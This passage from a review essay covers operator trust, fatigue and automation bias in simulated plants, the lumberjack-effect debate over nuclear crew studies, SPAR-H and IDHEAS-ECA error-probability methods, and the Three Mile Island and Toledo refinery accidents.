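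Bahner and colleagues contrast these results with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust of one function of a pump spread to its other function. But Muir and Moray asked students how much they trusted the pump, whereas Bahner and colleagues measured what students looked at, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. An operator could feel uneasy about an aid in general but change only the habit that had led to a mistake. A training course would need to include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, because practice with one does little for the other.

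Even then, some operators would follow bad advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* goes further and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. They can still reduce it, and a fall in missed faults from 80% to 18% is well worth having. More checking cannot solve the whole problem either, because about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. They may have misread the evidence, or discounted it because the aid disagreed.

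### Tired operators and wrong advice

The aid also made it possible to test the remaining part of Hockey's account, because operators would not expect a wrong diagnosis from an aid that had always been right. If people under strain protect the main task by checking less, they should be more likely than others to accept the wrong diagnosis.

Thirty-two engineering students ran the Berlin plant once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half of them had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and the other half had one that also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. In each session, they worked without the aid for 40 minutes, with it for two hours, and without it again for 40 minutes. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of its two hours in the second session, which was during the day for half of the students and at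 night for the other half.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Share of necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students checked more and made fewer errors, the opposite of what one would expect if people save effort by trusting the aid. A gap of at least seven to one would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is suggestive, but it rests on one decision by each student. In the daytime group, the students who caught the error had checked all the necessary readings, while those who followed the aid had checked 62% of them on average. This fits the explanation that the tired students did better because they checked more.

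Taking this care at night was harder for the students, who rated their effort higher and responded more slowly to a secondary task, as Hockey's model predicts. With the more automated aid, they managed faults as quickly at night as by day, but they had more trouble at night when they went back to working without it. This last result was weaker than the main one, but it is a concern for any plant that gives its night shift more automation to make up for fatigue.

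In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues studied the effect of time of day separately from that of sleep loss. They tested 49 people on the same plant at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon, without keeping anyone awake beforehand. The early group again monitored the plant more. When the aid gave its first wrong advice, the early group also checked more before acting than it had when the advice was right, while the afternoon group checked no more than before. The extra checks did no measurable good, as the accuracy of repairs did not differ significantly by time of day. On average, 17% of the repairs participants ordered were correct when the advice was wrong, compared with 89% when it was right.

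One explanation is training. The American participants had spent less than an hour learning the plant, while the Berlin students had a four-hour practice session and passed a 45-minute skills test before the experiment. People may check a reading without knowing what it should be. But lack of skill cannot explain everything, because the same participants got 66% of repairs right on a later fault when the aid gave no advice. Wrong advice seems to have left them worse off than no advice, although by the later fault they had also learned that the aid could fail.

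These results are hard to reconcile with Sauer's, in which people who had not slept looked at the plant less. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Sauer's participants had to keep a general watch on the plant, while the Berlin students had an alarm and a specific diagnosis that they had been explicitly warned to confirm. Tired people may be able to make the effort to answer a specific question but not to monitor a plant for hours. The early-morning participants complicate this explanation because they monitored more even before a fault occurred, though they had at least had the chance to sleep.

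Clegg and colleagues also gave participants a different task that combined tracking a target, managing fuel, listening for radio messages and watching for warning lights. At five in the morning, participants noticed 64% of the red warning lights, compared with 85% in the afternoon. The difference appeared only when the tracking was difficult, and people generally treat the lights as the least important part of that task. The early-morning participants therefore neglected the low-priority checks, as Hockey describes. The effect of fatigue on checking seems to depend on whether the operator regards the check as part of the main job or as an extra.

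### Mood, liking and reliance

Sleep loss and noise change how people feel, but neither Hull experiment was designed to change mood. The participants felt tired or anxious for a reason connected with the work, and these feelings came with changes in what they could do. An operator might also be cheerful or miserable because of something at home. If Lee and See are right that feelings shape trust directly, such a mood should change how much the operator trusts a controller, even though the mood has nothing to do with the controller.

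Stephanie Merritt tested this in *Affective Processes in Human-Automation Interactions* (2011). Participants watched film clips chosen to put them in a good or a bad mood, then searched X-ray images of luggage with help from a fictitious automated system. Several times during the task, Merritt asked how much they trusted the system, how much they liked it, and how accurate they thought the system and they themselves were. She treated liking as separate from trust because a person can enjoy using a system without believing that it will work.

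Happier participants trusted and liked the system more throughout the task. Early on, only liking predicted whether they relied on its advice, and trust became a predictor later. Perceived accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point. This is the clearest evidence here that an unrelated feeling can affect the use of automation.

The mood experiment used a luggage-screening task, and its participants were not plant operators. No process drifted out of range while they hesitated, and a film clip is a milder and more recent influence than a month of worry. Operators also usually know their automation well, whereas Merritt found that liking the system mattered most when it was new. Mood might therefore have more effect when a plant introduces a new aid than during an ordinary shift, but luggage screening alone is not enough evidence to conclude that.

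Relying on a system is also not the same as acting well. The sleep and noise experiments measured feelings and the quality of people's actions, but not trust. Merritt measured feelings, trust and reliance, but more reliance is an improvement only when the advice is good. In the second Berlin session, for example, the aid was right about 18 faults and wrong about one. A student whose good mood led him to accept every diagnosis would have been correct 18 times and saved a lot of effort, but he would have ordered the wrong repair for the other fault.

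## Nuclear control rooms: recovery from automation failure and the effect of stress

The Berlin students who had the more automated aid struggled at night when they had to work without it again. Many researchers see this as part of a general pattern, in which automating more of a job improves performance while the automation works but leaves the operator less able to cope when it fails. Most of the evidence comes from students in laboratories. When two researchers looked for the pattern among licensed nuclear crews, they did not find it, and the debate that followed was largely about what counts as an automation failure. Nuclear regulators also need to know how well crews cope when things go wrong, because they have to estimate how often a crew under stress will make the wrong decision.

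### The lumberjack effect

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Its main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or does more of the work within a stage.

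Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that every step up in automation raised the outcome, −1 means that every step lowered it, and 0 means no relation. The team then averaged the scores across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average score |
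|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the first is strong. In five of the nine experiments on breakdowns, more automation made recovery worse, and in the other four it had practically no effect. Workload fell in six experiments, rose sharply in two and did not change in four.

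The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing aids that only analyse information with aids that also choose what to do. Their scores were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch's team therefore advised designers to leave operators some part in deciding and acting wherever manual recovery matters. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, and one was the experiment with sleep-deprived students. The advice may be right, but two experiments on one simulated plant are limited evidence for such a strong effect on recovery.

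Rankings also don't show the size of an effect. A two-second delay in recovery counts the same as losing control of the plant, if the difference is statistically significant. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the shortage of real operators is an obvious weakness.

### A test with licensed crews

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the prediction in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Eight crews of three licensed operators took part at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. The experiment was not originally a test of the lumberjack effect. It seems to date from 2002, judging by their later talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

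The automation was a computerised procedure system, which guides a crew through the steps of a task. The crew did everything by hand in one version, and the computer did progressively more of the work in the other three. Each crew used all four versions in random order.

Each run began with a test of the reactor's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, as a relief valve did at Three Mile Island, and the procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew was supposed to close the block valve, a second valve in the same line. Later in the run, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the relief valves open again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant and cooling too fast. The stuck valve and the disturbance varied from run to run.

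More automation did not significantly change how fast the crews responded, how well they handled the fault or how heavy they found the workload. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers measured it after each run by asking operators how important eight plant readings had been and comparing their answers with those of experts. The difference in awareness between the four versions was only just significant (p = 0.05), though a test for a steady rise gave a clearer result (p = 0.01).

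One result did fit the lumberjack effect. The more automated the procedures were, the more difficulty operators said they had in carrying them out.

### Whether it was a fair test

Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns automation that breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas here a valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A working aid should help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so they saw no reason to expect more automation to do harm.

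This is a serious objection, but it does not invalidate the experiment. The procedure system could not get past the stuck valve, so the crews did lose its help when they needed it. But a system that stops at a step also gives the crew a clue that something is wrong, which the Berlin aid did not do when it named the wrong cause of a fault. At most, the Halden result shows that crews using highly automated systems can cope when the automation stops, and it is little evidence of how they cope when the automation keeps running but is wrong.

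The researchers also did not measure routine performance, so they could not test the claim that automation improves operators' performance in normal running but worsens it in a failure. Some evidence on this comes from an earlier experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed, which used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. But there seem to have been very few participants, and most were engineers, not licensed operators. They also worked alone and were free to ignore the procedure system.

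Sample size is a problem at Halden too, because eight crews provide only eight performance scores for each version of the system. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this and the other criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and still found none. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the 94% figure assumes an effect of a certain size, and a smaller one could still matter in a reactor.

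The measure of situation awareness is harder to defend. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspect that the questions partly tested general knowledge of the plant. That would not easily explain the rise, however, because the same operators used all four versions and knew the plant equally well each time. More automation may have left them freer to work out which readings mattered. By the end of a run, they may also have understood a situation that had confused them when the valve stuck.

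A further difficulty is that the lumberjack effect mainly concerns failures that operators do not expect, but every run included a stuck relief valve. After the first one, the crews had good reason to expect another. The task was still hard, and some crews found the solution late or never found it.

The two sides also disagree about the operators' own reports of difficulty. Wickens's team thinks these reports deserve more weight because the questions closely matched what the lumberjack effect predicts. The reports could equally reflect a dislike of unfamiliar software. An operator who finds a system awkward may still perform well with it by making extra effort, as the sleepless participants in Sauer's experiment did to maintain their performance.

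Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for support in other realistic studies. Three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used military personnel or air traffic controllers and measured recovery or situation awareness, and none found that more automation made either worse. One of the three had only six participants, and another had only three for each level of automation. In a fourth experiment, airline pilots in a full-scope simulator performed better with more automation while it worked. The meta-analysis cites this experiment as an example of the full trade-off, in which more automation also makes performance worse when it fails, but its table of results has no score for the pilots' recovery.

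In a 2009 Halden experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped only when something failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators had kept up. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected fall in performance had not occurred. The evidence is weak because the search was exploratory and not a controlled comparison, but the experiment involved far more automation than a procedure system does.

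Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. More automation can make recovery worse in simple tasks, especially when the operator no longer chooses what to do. Nobody has shown that this happens to licensed nuclear crews, and the Halden experiment is a good reason not to assume it. But the experiment is too small, and too unlike a real automation failure, to support Jamieson and Skraaning's view that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they made the stronger claim that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If so, results from one simulated reactor would be a poor guide to another, and their own results would also be of little use to designers.

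Newer nuclear studies cast doubt on the other half of the claim, that more automation makes routine work easier. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports two simulator studies for the NRC in which participants followed emergency procedures as part of a three-person crew. The studies compared automation that acts only if the operator agrees with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind sped up responses on some tasks but increased workload in some scenarios, particularly on simpler tasks. A likely reason is that operators have limited time to object, whereas the first kind of automation waits for them to agree.

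### What counts as an automation failure

The distillation column that drained after its level sensor failed shows why automation failure is hard to define. The controller responded to the faulty reading as its designers intended. An engineer could therefore say that the sensor failed and the automation did not, but an operator watching the column empty would be unlikely to agree.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and a colleague argue that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly makes it unclear what a theory predicts. They use three aviation incidents to show what a narrow definition leaves out, and they classify the trouble that automation causes into three kinds.

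| Kind of failure | Example in a plant |
|---|---|
| Part of the automation stops working | A controller loses power |
| The automation works as designed but does the wrong thing | A controller acts on a false level reading |
| Operator and automation misunderstand each other | A controller changes mode and the operator cannot tell |

On this view, the stuck valve at Halden was a fair test, because real automation often fails because of the equipment around it. At least one prominent defender of the lumberjack effect agrees on that point but rejects the rest of the experiment. However, if the wider definition counts almost any trouble in an automated plant as an automation failure, a prediction about such failures becomes very hard to test. Operators know what is missing when a controller loses power and can take over, but they have to discover the fault first when it is acting on a false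 reading. There is no reason to expect more automation to affect both situations equally.

Fifteen commentaries followed. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, compares the dispute with the long argument over how to define trust, and suggests that researchers accept several definitions of failure for different purposes. This works as long as each experiment states which kind of failure it used. Onnasch's team counted only complete breakdowns when they scored recovery, and used the situation awareness category for cases where operators followed wrong advice. Researchers disagree about Halden partly because they compare its stuck valve with breakdowns of a different kind.

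*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that specialists in human performance should worry less about how automation fails and more about whether its displays show the crew what it is doing. Operators need that information whatever has gone wrong, but designers can't decide what to display without some idea of which failures to expect.

### Displays that show what the automation is doing

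Designers call automation transparent in two opposite senses. In some fields, such as remote operation, a transparent system works so smoothly that the user forgets it is there. In research on operators, it is one whose goals, actions and limits the operator can see. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how much the choice can matter. Boeing designed one of the aircraft's flight-control functions to be transparent in the first sense, so that pilots would not notice it. When a faulty sensor triggered it, the function repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed.

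In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested the second kind of transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. In the first two, the displays showed what small automatic devices around the plant were doing, such as controllers, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and programs that switch groups of components on and off in sequence. Crews performed better with these displays. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

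One possible reason is that operators can see less of what small devices are doing. With Bainbridge's slowly clogging pipe, for example, a display of the controller's actions would give the operator new information. A procedure system works through steps the crew already knows, so an extra display may add little. But the third experiment changed both the automation and how the displays presented it, so its results do not show which made the difference. Skraaning and Jamieson recommend transparency for small devices and caution about larger automated systems. That caution applies to the automation plants are now most interested in adding, such as software that diagnoses faults and recommends actions.

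Designers also hope that transparency will help operators trust automation more appropriately. The evidence is patchy, and much of it comes from military experiments. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a widely used military model that specifies what an automated aid should reveal about its plans, reasoning and expectations. Some tests found convincing effects on trust, while others found them only in certain parts of the data. Gains in situation awareness were small or absent. Test designers also disagreed about which information belonged to which level of the model, so two tests of the same level could use quite different displays.

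Even a clear rise in trust would not prove that a display works, because a good display of a bad controller should lower trust. To test calibration, researchers would have to vary both how well the automation performs and how much the display shows about it, then check whether trust rises and falls with performance.

The level of automation may also have little effect on trust. In the studies by Watkins and colleagues, trust ratings did not differ overall between automation that waited for participants' agreement and automation that went ahead without it. Participants' general trust in automation before the task mattered more, since it predicted how they used and judged the system. Some people expect automation to be perfect, and Watkins and colleagues suggest that training could account for such differences.

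### How safety analysts count stress

Regulators have to estimate how likely a plant is to suffer a serious accident before researchers have settled these questions. They use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that operators will make a mistake, then combine it with the failure rates of pumps and valves. The calculation includes stress as a separate factor, but not trust.

In SPAR-H, the NRC's older method, the analyst starts with a basic error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known action. The analyst then multiplies this rate by eight factors, including stress, available time, complexity, and experience and training. Each factor is 1 under normal conditions and higher when errors are more likely. The stress factor is 2 for high stress and 5 for extreme stress.

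Suppose that a crew has to work out why the reactor is losing coolant, and that the only unusual condition is extreme stress. The probability of a wrong diagnosis is

0.01 × 5 = 0.05

or one in 20. If there is also barely enough time, which has a factor of 10, the probability rises to 0.5. If the problem is highly complex as well, with a factor of 5, simple multiplication gives 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

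P = (base rate × F) ÷ (base rate × (F − 1) + 1)

F is the product of all the factors, here 5 × 10 × 5 = 250. The result is 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or about 0.72. The NRC, in guidance for its analysts, adds a step for mistakes that depend on one another, since a crew that has misread a situation is more likely to get the next decision wrong.

SPAR-H's arithmetic is much more precise than the concepts behind it. Its definition of stress covers mental strain, excessive workload, physical discomfort and time pressure, although the experiments on operators show that these can have quite different effects. The definition also makes it easy to count time pressure twice. A crew that is short of time will usually feel stressed by it, so an analyst may multiply the error probability by 10 for the lack of time and then by 5 for the resulting stress.

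The multipliers have a weak basis in data. The SPAR-H manual did not make their origin clear, so Boring and Blackman (2007) set out to explain it in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Much of the method comes from a 1983 handbook that relied heavily on expert judgement. Laboratory results give only a rough check. In Sauer's noise experiment, participants missed about 1.7 times as many tank readings while the noise was on, which is close to SPAR-H's factor for high stress. But the experiment measured forgotten readings rather than misdiagnosed faults, and its stressor was 80 decibels of drilling noise, which is very different from the fear of a reactor accident. Experimenters cannot reproduce that fear, because crews in a simulator know that nobody will die, so the factor of 5 for extreme stress is likely to remain a judgement.

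### What newer methods have changed

The NRC published IDHEAS-ECA, the method described earlier, in October 2022 and plans to gradually replace SPAR-H with it. IDHEAS-ECA has a separate calculation for time, which removes some of the double counting, though time pressure can still count as a cause of mistakes.

IDHEAS-ECA also combines most of its factors by adding their effects. If two conditions each make an error five times as likely, SPAR-H multiplies the two factors and gets 25. IDHEAS-ECA adds the two increases of 4 to the starting value of 1 and gets 9. With a basic error rate of 1%, the chance of failure is 25% under SPAR-H and 9% under IDHEAS-ECA. The choice between adding and multiplying can therefore affect the result more than the exact weight an analyst gives to stress.

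Better data would help to settle such choices, and the NRC now collects them in several ways. According to Watkins and colleagues, it sponsors controlled experiments with licensed operators at Halden, keeps a database of how crews perform in simulator training, and runs its own simulator studies with novices and former operators. Training records are especially useful because they cover real crews doing their own jobs. But the crews know that they are training and that something is about to go wrong, so the records are probably more informative about the effects of complexity and time than about those of fear or surprise. Watkins and colleagues also report a lack of data on errors that depend on one another, and on errors in which operators do something harmful instead of failing to act. The second gap is a problem for research on interventions, because an operator who takes over unnecessarily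 or does the wrong thing makes this kind of error.

The change of method was still under way in 2025. In a memo that January, the NRC (2025) reported that analysts had used IDHEAS-ECA to recalculate the operator errors in its standard plant models, examined how the new figures might change the estimated risk of core damage, and recommended improvements to the method and its instructions. A Chinese study, *IDHEAS-ECA方法在核电厂严重事故下人员可靠性分析中的应用*, applied SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA to a severe accident in which operators have to inject water into the reactor's cooling circuit. It concluded that SPAR-H has no empirical support for such conditions and that IDHEAS-ECA suits them better. The study based this conclusion on how the methods work and did not compare their predictions with what crews actually did.

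In November 2025, the NRC also invited comments, due by 26 January 2026, on a report about errors that depend on one another, according to PRIA (2025), a website that tracks US regulations. Dependence between errors can affect the calculation more than the stress factor does. Suppose a crew has a 5% chance of misdiagnosing a fault and a 5% chance of misreading a later check that would reveal the mistake. If the two errors are independent, both will happen 0.25% of the time. If a crew that believes the wrong diagnosis always misreads the check as well, both will happen 5% of the time, 20 times as often.

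## Two accidents: Three Mile Island and the Toledo refinery

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators wrongly believed a valve was closed because an indicator light seemed to show that it was. This belief made a second misleading reading look convincing, and they cut back the emergency water that was protecting the reactor. At a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022, operators received thousands of alarms in a day, and a series of interventions that each seemed sensible ended in a fire that killed two workers. Investigators have good records of what the equipment did in both accidents but know much less about what the operators were thinking and feeling.

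### The valve that had not closed

The accident began at 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when a pump that supplied water to the steam generators stopped while the plant was running at 97% power. The safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, part of the report of the Kemeny Commission, a presidential inquiry. The steam generators were no longer carrying heat away properly, so pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the circuit at the right pressure, opened to let steam out.

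The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, the instruments showed that a "close" signal had been sent to the valve. No instrument on the panel measured whether the valve had closed.

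The second misleading reading was the water level in the pressuriser. No instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core, so operators judged it from this level. That normally works, because water in the pressuriser means the circuit below it is full. But steam was escaping from the top of the pressuriser, and the pressure fell so far that water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. Steam from the boiling water pushed more water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the circuit as a whole was losing water.

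High-pressure pumps had automatically started injecting emergency cooling water. When the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, they concluded that the pumps were adding too much. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because it would then have no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure, so they cut back the flow. As a result, they did not replace the water that was escaping, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade body.

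In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons left the circuit, more than a third of its capacity. The core overheated and suffered severe damage. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) records no deaths or injuries and a cost of US$973 million in 2012 dollars. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had closed a backup valve in the same line or left the injection pumps running.

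The operators watched the level closely and acted on it quickly, so they were not complacent. But the plant would have been safer if they had done nothing.

### Command and position

The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, so they concluded that there was no leak and that the high level meant the circuit was full. Each step followed logically, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

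Operators have good reason to trust such a light, because valves nearly always move when the control system tells them to. Suppose a valve sticks once in every 200 attempts to close it. A light that shows only the command will be right 99.5% of the time, but it will never reveal a stuck valve. Operators trust the light more each time the valve closes normally, even though those closings don't test whether the light can reveal a stuck valve. To calibrate their trust, operators need to know what an indicator measures as well as how often it has been right.

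A sensor on the valve itself would have been better, though position sensors can also fail. The other protection is to compare the indicator with the measured process state. If the pumps had been overfilling a closed circuit, its pressure should have risen, but it was low. The operators' belief was reasonable when they first saw the light but became harder to defend as the pressure stayed low. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* attributes much of this to deficient training, which had left the operators unprepared for what happened.

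### A day of upsets at Toledo

BP ran the Toledo refinery for a joint venture with Husky, a Canadian oil company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the accident from control system records, radio recordings and interviews. The Board is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue fines.

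The accident involved four connected vessels. The crude tower distils crude oil, and the lightest liquid, a highly flammable one called naphtha, collects in an overhead drum. Some of the naphtha normally goes to a hydrotreater for further processing, and some goes to a gas plant, where it removes sulphur compounds from gas in an absorber tower. The cleaned gas flows to a fuel gas drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers and should contain almost no liquid.

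| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September, 11:45 p.m. | Water in the overhead drum begins to overflow into the naphtha |
| 20 September, 8:12 a.m. | A shaking pipe breaks; the hydrotreater shuts down and operators bypass the gas plant |
| 10:20 a.m. to 4:17 p.m. | Pressure in the crude tower passes the relief setting 11 times |
| 3 to 4 p.m. | Managers and engineers decide to keep the tower running |
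| 4:56 p.m. | A night-shift operator begins cutting light crude oil from the feed |
| 5:41 p.m. | Operators send excess naphtha to the bypassed gas plant |
| 6:09 p.m. | Naphtha overflows into the fuel gas drum |
| 6:20 p.m. | Naphtha reaches a furnace |
| 6:27 p.m. | The refinery coordinator orders a shutdown |
| 6:32 to 6:39 p.m. | Two field workers release naphtha onto the ground |
| 6:46 p.m. | The vapour ignites |
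| 7:04 p.m. | An operator closes the naphtha valve to the gas plant |

The trouble started with another misleading level reading. During maintenance that summer, the refinery had replaced the instrument that measured water at the bottom of the overhead drum. Water used to spill into the naphtha line at a reading of 100%, but with the new instrument it spilled at 69%, and nobody had told the operators. On the evening of 19 September, an operator partly closed the drum's water outlet to send more water to another unit. The reading climbed to 69% and stopped because the extra water was leaving with the naphtha.

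The water upset the gas plant and raised the pressure at the hydrotreater. By about 7:13 the next morning, a relief valve there was opening and closing so violently that one worker compared it to a jackhammer. Field workers asked at 7:48 to bypass that section of pipe. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started a minute earlier and the workers could no longer reach the bypass valve. The pipe broke at 8:12 and released naphtha, which did not ignite, probably because the workers quickly sprayed it with water.

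With the hydrotreater shut down and the gas plant bypassed, naphtha from the crude tower could go only to storage. The word "bypassed" was misleading because operators had stopped naphtha from entering the gas plant, but gas could still flow both through the absorber tower and around it. If the tower filled with liquid, the liquid could flow back through the gas inlet and along the bypass line into the fuel gas drum.

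### The interventions that led to the fire

Soon after the night shift arrived, one operator decided that the tower was receiving too much light crude oil for a refinery with no hydrotreater. Light crude made up about 32% of the feed, and he cut it to zero in about 15 minutes. He wanted the tower to produce less naphtha, but the sudden change upset it and made it produce more. At about 5:40, the level in the overhead drum rose from 47% to 89% in five minutes.

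If the overhead drum had overfilled, liquid could have reached a compressor and shut down another unit. The two operators at the console needed somewhere to put the naphtha. They saw that a drum beyond the gas plant was only 36% full and opened the valve to the gas plant, not knowing that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the absorber tower. The tower filled in about 14 minutes. The level in the overhead drum fell, as the operators intended, but naphtha was now overflowing from the tower into a vessel that fed the furnaces.

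An operator noticed the alarm on the fuel gas drum and asked field workers to check it. They found the liquid level above the top of the drum's sight glass and opened drains to the flare system and the sewer. The operator told them to drain the drum "as fast as you guys can". But naphtha was entering the gas plant at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the most the meter could show, and the drain to the flare could remove only about 9,800. The sewer drain added capacity but was not a closed system. The safe remedy was to stop the flow at its source, which nobody in the control room had yet identified.

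Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, stayed at the drum. One was a field worker and the other a trainee. They opened small valves that drained onto the ground, then uncovered and opened a larger maintenance valve. Their colleagues believed that the drum contained its usual liquid, a non-flammable solution of water and amine (a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas), and the brothers may have believed the same. They wore breathing apparatus, which protects against hydrogen sulphide but not against fire. A nearby gas detector sounded its horn, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The vapour probably ignited at the crude furnace, and both men died of their burns.

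The level gauges on the drum might have identified the liquid. One used radar and read correctly. The other inferred the level from the weight of the liquid, and engineers had calibrated it for amine and water, with a density of 0.998 relative to water. The naphtha's density was about 0.67, so with liquid covering the gauge's whole range it read

0.67 ÷ 0.998 = 67%

and its highest alarm never sounded. The gap between the two gauges was a sign that the drum held something lighter than amine solution. At 6:32, the brothers opened a valve on the second gauge, and its reading fell to zero. An operator then radioed that the level seemed to be coming down, although the drum was still full.

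### How many alarms is too many?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms at the console between 6:50 in the morning and 6:49 in the evening. Twelve hours contain 72 ten-minute periods, so the average was

3,712 ÷ 72 = 51.6 alarms every ten minutes

or one about every 12 seconds. Industry guidance commonly defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, on the view that one person can't analyse and respond to more. By that standard, the console averaged about five times the flood threshold for 12 hours. It had fewer than ten alarms in only two of the ten-minute periods after 7 a.m. One of these began at 4:20 p.m., while the night shift was arriving, so the incoming operators may have got too calm an impression of the plant.

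The threshold is for one operator, the normal staffing for this console, but two were working on the night shift. One had recently qualified and had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other, with six years' experience, had come in to help. Two operators would raise the threshold to 20, and the 12-hour average would be about 2.6 times that. During the night shift, the console received between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes, or 12 to 140 for each operator, so even the quietest period was above the threshold. Dividing by two also understates each operator's workload, because operators who share a console have to keep each other informed.

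The number of alarms overstates the number of separate problems, since one unsteady reading can set off the same alarm repeatedly. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources produced almost half. If each source had sounded only once, there would have been almost three-quarters fewer alarms, but still 27 every ten minutes, or between 13 and 14 for each operator.

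Operators may also have missed the most useful alarm because it repeated so often. The alarm for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking, sounded more than any other, including 22 times in a minute at 6:30. The Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Simple settings can prevent such repeats, for example by blocking an alarm from sounding again until the reading has moved well back inside its limit, while a more ambitious remedy is AI that advises operators during a flood of alarms.

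Ten alarms in ten minutes is a rule of thumb, and the real limit depends on the plant, the alarms and the person. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, uses a looser scale for the period after a major upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as so excessive that the operator will probably stop using the alarm system. Over those last 75 minutes, the average was 102 alarms per ten minutes, which is just inside the worst category for one operator but in the hard-to-cope-with range for two sharing the load equally.

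Companies can meet the usual alarm target and still have floods like this. The main industry standard recommends that a console be in flood for less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, which could all fall in one shift. In the first three months of 2022, the Toledo console was in flood between 0.2% and 1.3% of the time. Those figures are a poor guide to what an operator would face on the worst day of the year.

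### What is known about the operators' state

Nobody measured stress or workload at Toledo that day. The evidence about how people felt varies in quality, and the Board inferred much of what it wrote about their feelings.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Field workers feared that the shaking pipe would break | Radio recordings from that morning |
| An operator felt "very overwhelmed" before the fire | Interview afterwards |
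| An operator thought this was a "normal upset" | Interview afterwards |
| The alarm flood delayed the response to the fuel gas drum | Inference from the times of the alarms and the radio call |
| Overload stopped operators from finding the source of the naphtha | Inference, which the Board words cautiously |
| The brothers thought that they were draining amine solution | Inference from what their colleagues believed |

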